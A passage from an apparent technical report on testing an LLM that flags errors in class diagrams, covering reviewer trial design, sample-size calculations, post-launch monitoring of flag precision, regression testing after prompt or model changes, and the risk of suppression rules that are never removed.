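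The main drawback of a full first pass is the time it takes. At three minutes per element, reading all 375 elements in the garage checker's test would take about 19 hours, compared with seven hours for the flags and unclassified elements. In a quicker version, the reviewer lists what the specification requires before opening the diagram. This takes a few minutes for the six sentences about the garage, and the list can reveal a missing address that no flag would show. A full first pass is easier to justify in safety-critical work, at least for the most dangerous parts of the system.

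Teams can also check a random sample of the elements that the checker marked as aligned. This works well for estimating how many errors the checker approves, but it can easily miss the errors themselves. If three of the 234 aligned elements were wrong, a sample of 50 would have only a 52% chance of including at least one of them, and reading the sample would take two and a half hours. Samples become more useful when a team combines them across projects. If 300 sampled elements contain no errors, the long-run error rate among aligned elements is probably below 1%, provided the projects are similar.

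Seeded errors can give reviewers the kind of feedback that led to the improvement in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In a practice diagram, some seeded errors have no flags and a few correct elements have false ones. Reviewers learn immediately afterwards which elements they got wrong. Nobody has tested whether this practice makes modellers less reliant on a checker. The diagrams take time to prepare, and easy errors can make reviewers overconfident. Mahmud recommends using real defects where possible.

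The easiest remedy is to drop the proposed label "verified correct" for aligned elements. The label may reassure novices, but it could also stop people from checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied what happens when reviewers think an AI's drafts are better than they are. Twenty-nine of 40 reviewers looked nothing up when told that 3% of drafts had errors, but all 40 looked something up when told the real figure, 30%. The false assurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. The reviewers seem to have been LLMs, so people may behave differently.

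If a tool removed every mark, reviewers could no longer tell unclassified elements from aligned ones, and would have to read 325 elements instead of 91 to find the 24 missed errors. The tool could instead mark unclassified elements as "not confirmed" and show exactly what the checker compared when a reviewer selects an aligned element. For the attribute "date", the note might read "According to sentence 3, a service has a date. The type was not checked."

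## Testing the assistant with reviewers and monitoring it in use

No published study seems to have measured what modellers do when an LLM flags a possible error. Researchers have tested assistants that suggest new elements or draft whole diagrams, and the designs of those tests show what a trial of an error checker should do differently.

### Tests of assistants that suggest elements

For *On the Utility of Domain Modeling Assistance with Large Language Models* (2024), Ben Chaaben, Burgueño and colleagues asked 30 people in Montreal and Malaga to draw class diagrams with a tool that uses GPT-3 to suggest classes, attributes and associations. Each participant modelled a hotel, an online shop and a bank, and had about ten minutes for each. Suggestions appeared automatically in one task and on request in another. In the third, they appeared only after the participant had finished modelling unaided,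 and this unaided work served as the baseline.

| | No suggestions | On request | Automatic | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (min:sec) | 10:23 | 8:29 | 8:07 | 13:26 |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 21% | 33% | 11% |
| Share of the diagram that came from suggestions | – | 33% | 56% | 8% |

The paper's introduction says that the tool saves time "significantly", but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.09, so the saving of about 20% could be due to chance. Participants also rated the suggestions at the end highly for usefulness, even though they accepted the fewest of them.

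None of the study's five research questions addressed whether the finished diagrams were correct. A diagram that takes two minutes less to make and gets half its content from GPT-3 could have more or fewer errors.

In *Towards Human-in-the-Loop LLM-Enabled Domain Modeling* (Silva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an LLM drafts the model, and a program with fixed rules then prompts the user with questions about the draft's most uncertain parts. *Human-LLM collaborative domain modeling* (Silva Mercado, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a human-in-the-loop framework with an empirical assessment. In this work, people build a model with an LLM, which is a different task from judging the errors an LLM flags in a model that a person drew.

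*The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026) reports an experiment that did count mistakes. In it, 127 students built domain models from user stories, which are short descriptions of what users want. One group started from an LLM's draft with few wrong elements, another from a draft with few missing elements, and a third from nothing. The drafts helped students identify relationships more accurately, but students kept 67% of the wrong classes in the drafts, compared with 85% of the right ones. If the researchers had counted only correct classes, they would have missed most of this problem.

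In *Automated Feedback on Student-Generated UML and ER Diagrams Using Large Language Models*, Gürtl, Schimetta and colleagues (2025) present a tool that compares a student's diagram with the teacher's and gives hints about the differences. They evaluated it by interviewing two lecturers and four teaching assistants, and four of the six had doubts about its reliability. They also cite an experiment in which UMLegend, a teaching game that notifies students of errors as they draw, increased the correctness of diagrams by 11%. UMLegend compares the diagram with a single reference solution, so the result is only indirect evidence for a checker that reads prose.

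### What happened with requirements and code

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 students looked for problems such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers in the requirements for two simple video games. Half of them worked alone in the first session and with ChatGPT a week later, and the others did the reverse. With ChatGPT, their F1 score for finding problems was about 8% lower, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and they saved no time. The students could ask ChatGPT anything, so the result may not apply to a tool that shows specific flags.

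The experiment also shows why a trial should keep each person in one group. Broccia and colleagues estimate that students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions and those who began with it by about 7%, and they suggest that early use of an LLM slows learning. But the groups switched conditions for the second session, so the design can't cleanly separate the effect of the tool from that of the order. Everyone also inspected the same document first, and the second one may have been easier.

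The closest precedent for the missing trial comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with seeded problems. They worked without help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that was presented as AI-generated and correctly listed every seeded problem.

In Tufano and colleagues' study of code review, reviewers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported and mostly looked at the places it pointed to. They found more low-severity problems than reviewers without help, but not more high-severity ones. Even a perfect review saved no time, because reviewers still had to check each comment against the code. The study didn't include deliberately false comments, so the 89% could mean that the comments were good or that the reviewers were uncritical.

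### A trial with three groups

A trial of a model checker could randomly assign reviewers to one of three groups:

- **No flags:** Reviewers get the diagram and the specification.
- **Flags alone:** The tool also marks the suspected elements, such as the "place" end in the garage diagram.
- **Flags with evidence:** The tool adds the contradicting sentence and the LLM's reason.

The two groups with flags should get the same flags, so that only the evidence differs. The researchers should balance the groups by experience, as Broccia and colleagues did. They should also use several diagrams, so that the result doesn't depend on one confusing specification.

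Suppose each reviewer gets ten seeded errors, of which the checker flags seven and misses three, close to the garage checker's recall of 68%. Each reviewer also gets three false flags, so 70% of the flags are right. The false flags should be ones the checker actually raised, with the LLM's original reasons, because mistakes invented by a researcher may be too easy to dismiss. The flag about hypotheses in Galaxy Sleuth would be a good choice.

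Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which group a diagram came from compares it with the answer key. An error counts as fixed only if the new version is right, so a reviewer who changes one wrong multiplicity to another hasn't fixed it.

These invented results show why the trial needs several outcomes:

| Average per reviewer | No flags | Flags alone | Flags with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 5 | 7 | 7 |
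| Errors left, of the seven the checker finds | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors left, of the three the checker misses | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct elements damaged | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Minutes spent | 40 | 40 | 45 |

A reviewer with either kind of flag fixes two more errors than one without flags. If each fixed error saves 30 minutes and each damaged element loses 30, flags alone save a net 15 minutes per reviewer compared with no flags, and flags with evidence save 40. In the third row, reviewers with flags fail to fix more of the errors that the checker misses, which would indicate that they rely too much on the absence of a flag.

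The researchers could add a fourth group that gets flags only on request. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to see the LLM's review straight away, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But the test in Montreal and Malaga showed that what people like can differ from what they use.

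### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose reviewers fix 50% of errors without flags, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 70%. By the usual standards, it should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. These standards give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula:

errors per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

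Nine reviewers with ten errors each would be enough if every error were an independent trial. But a careful reviewer will fix most of the ten and a hasty one only a few, so ten errors from one person carry less information than ten from different people. The within-reviewer correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 if each reviewer fixes either all the errors or none. With a correlation of 0.1, the required number of errors grows by this factor:

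1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

At a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs about 171 errors per group, or 18 reviewers with ten errors each, which makes 54 reviewers for three groups. Giving each reviewer 20 errors instead reduces the group size only from 18 to 14. Nobody knows the correlation for model review. If it were 0.3, each group would need 34 reviewers with ten errors each, so the researchers should estimate it in a pilot and leave some margin.

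Eighteen reviewers per group are also too few for some of the most interesting questions. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 throughout.

| Difference to detect | Cases per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed rise from 50% to 70% | 10 errors | 18 |
| Errors fixed rise from 70% to 80% | 10 errors | 56 |
| False flags accepted fall from 40% to 20% | 3 false flags | 32 |
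| False flags accepted fall from 40% to 20% | 6 false flags | 20 |

Flags may well help reviewers a lot, with evidence adding only a little more. In that case, a trial with 18 reviewers per group could show that flags work but not whether the evidence does. Evidence might help mainly by exposing false flags. If each reviewer sees three false flags, the trial needs 32 reviewers per group to detect even a halving of the share of false flags they accept. Showing six false flags each reduces this to 20 per group, but only 54% of the flags would then be right, and reviewers might become more suspicious than in normal use.

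The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance. Comparing all three groups with each other while keeping the overall risk of a chance finding at 5% would raise the number of reviewers needed in the first row from 18 to 23 per group.

Recruiting reviewers will take some effort. Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers, and 32 completed at least one review. At that rate, a trial with 54 reviewers would need about 140 invitations.

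### What to monitor after launch

A trial lasts an hour or two per person, while a team may use the checker for years. Rahmanian and colleagues found no study that followed an LLM modelling tool throughout a project. A team that introduces a checker therefore has to collect its own evidence.

The log records each flag, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. A second person judges a sample of the logged flags without knowing what the reviewer decided. That person should see each element as it was when the checker flagged it.

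Suppose reviewers accept 140 flags in a month and dismiss 60. A second person judges 40 from each group and finds that 36 of the accepted flags and ten of the dismissed ones were right. The team can then estimate the totals:

- **Accepted flags:** 90% of 140 were right, so reviewers acted on about 126 correct flags and 14 false ones.
- **Dismissed flags:** 25% of 60 were right, so reviewers rejected about 15 correct flags.
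- **Precision:** About 141 of the 200 flags were right, or 71%.

Combining the two samples without weighting would give 46 out of 80, or 58%, which is too low because dismissed flags make up half of the sample but only 30% of all flags. The 71% estimate could be off by about eight points either way by chance. At three minutes per flag, judging the 80 flags takes four hours.

The team also needs a random sample of elements without flags, with separate counts for unclassified and aligned ones. Together, the log and the samples provide these figures:

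| Figure | What it reveals | What to do if it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for each kind of element | Whether these flags are worth showing | Require more "yes" votes, or hide this kind of flag, if precision is below break-even |
| False flags among accepted ones | Correct elements that reviewers damage | Put the specification sentence first and remove one-click fixes |
| Correct flags among dismissed ones | Errors that reviewers saw and left | Improve the reasons, or show fewer false flags |
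| Errors among elements without flags | What the checker misses | Lower the threshold, or have people check these elements |
| Flags that nobody opened | Too many flags, or bad timing | Show fewer, or show them at another stage |
| Minutes per diagram | The cost of review | Recalculate the break-even precision |

If precision falls below break-even only because modellers are making fewer mistakes, the team should still raise the threshold, but it should not conclude that the checker has become worse.

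Withdrawing the checker is justified if the damage from accepted false flags and the time spent on review outweigh the benefit of the errors fixed, or if diagrams reviewed with the checker contain more remaining errors than similar diagrams reviewed without it. In safety-critical work, a single dangerous error caused by a false flag should be enough to suspend that kind of flag until someone has found the cause. The team should set these limits before launch, when nobody is attached to the tool yet.

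Acceptance rates don't show whether a checker saves time, so time needs a separate comparison. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company accepted 73.8% of an LLM reviewer's comments, but the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the tool. In one project it rose by almost two hours, and in another it fell by about three. The tool may not have caused these changes, since other things could have changed too. A modelling team can get a fairer comparison by introducing the checker in randomly chosen projects first and measuring closing times in both those projects and the others.

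### Repeating the test after every change

A new LLM or prompt can change the verdicts on elements that nobody has edited. The team should keep a fixed set of diagrams with known errors and known correct elements, and test the assistant on it before each change goes live. The team should also repeat the test on a schedule, because a provider may update an LLM without changing its name.

The most useful way to compare two versions of the assistant is to compare their verdicts on the same elements. Suppose the new version flags eight correct elements that the old one left alone, and no longer flags two that the old one flagged by mistake. If the two versions were equally good, a split of 8 to 2 or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so these counts alone don't establish that the new version is worse. Someone should read the ten cases before deciding. Eight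 false flags with the same cause, such as a new misreading of "can have", are worth fixing even if the overall difference could be due to chance.

If the builder keeps adjusting the prompt until the test score looks good, the score will stop predicting performance on new diagrams. The team should therefore hold back some diagrams from this tuning and add new ones from recent projects.

Repeating the full trial with reviewers after every change would be too expensive. A smaller trial makes sense when the change affects what reviewers see, such as the wording of the reasons or the position of the fix button. An LLM that writes more persuasive reasons could lead reviewers to accept more false flags even if its precision stays the same.

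### Suppression rules that nobody removes

After dismissing the same kind of flag several times, a modeller will want the tool to stop raising it. A suppression rule does this, but a team can easily forget the rule exists.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied how such rules build up in computer security by analysing nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a detection rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, such as one for a particular backup program. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and withdrew them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

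One rule raises an alarm when a program loads a component that backup software uses and that ransomware uses just before it encrypts files. At first, the rule excluded individual programs by name. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders and added a comment asking users to replace that exclusion with a list of the exact programs they use. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

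Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a detection rule when it raises an alarm, so an exclusion stops the alarms that would lead someone to reconsider it. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. About three quarters of the removals of exclusions happened within a year, and exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a type of attack as on other rules.

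The study doesn't show how many exclusions were mistakes, and many probably still serve their purpose. The counts come from a program that classified the changes. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 83% of the additions the program had detected were real.

In a modelling tool, the danger depends on how broad the suppression rule is. After dismissing the flag about hypotheses in Galaxy Sleuth, a modeller could choose among three rules:

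| Suppression rule | What it could hide |
|---|---|
| Hide this flag until the element or the sentence changes | Very little |
| Ignore contradictions about when something can happen | A correct flag based on "At any time, a car is in at most one garage" |
| Ignore all multiplicities in this project | Every wrong multiplicity, including the one at the "place" end |

Instructions in the prompt can have the same effect. For example, telling the LLM to ignore time, as Shimangaud and colleagues suggest, would in effect apply the middle rule to every project.

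Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose three remedies that would also suit a model checker. Each exclusion could have an expiry or review date, the tool could show what protection a proposed exclusion would remove, and broad exclusions could require a justification. A modelling team can measure the lost protection by running the checker on its test diagrams with and without the exclusion. If the checker finds 50 known errors without it and 41 with it, the exclusion hides nine, and the modeller can see which ones before saving it.

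The ordinary monitoring figures won't show this loss. Reviewers make no decisions on hidden flags, so precision and acceptance may both rise while the checker catches fewer errors. The tool should therefore keep recording the flags that each rule hides, and the monthly sample should include some of them.
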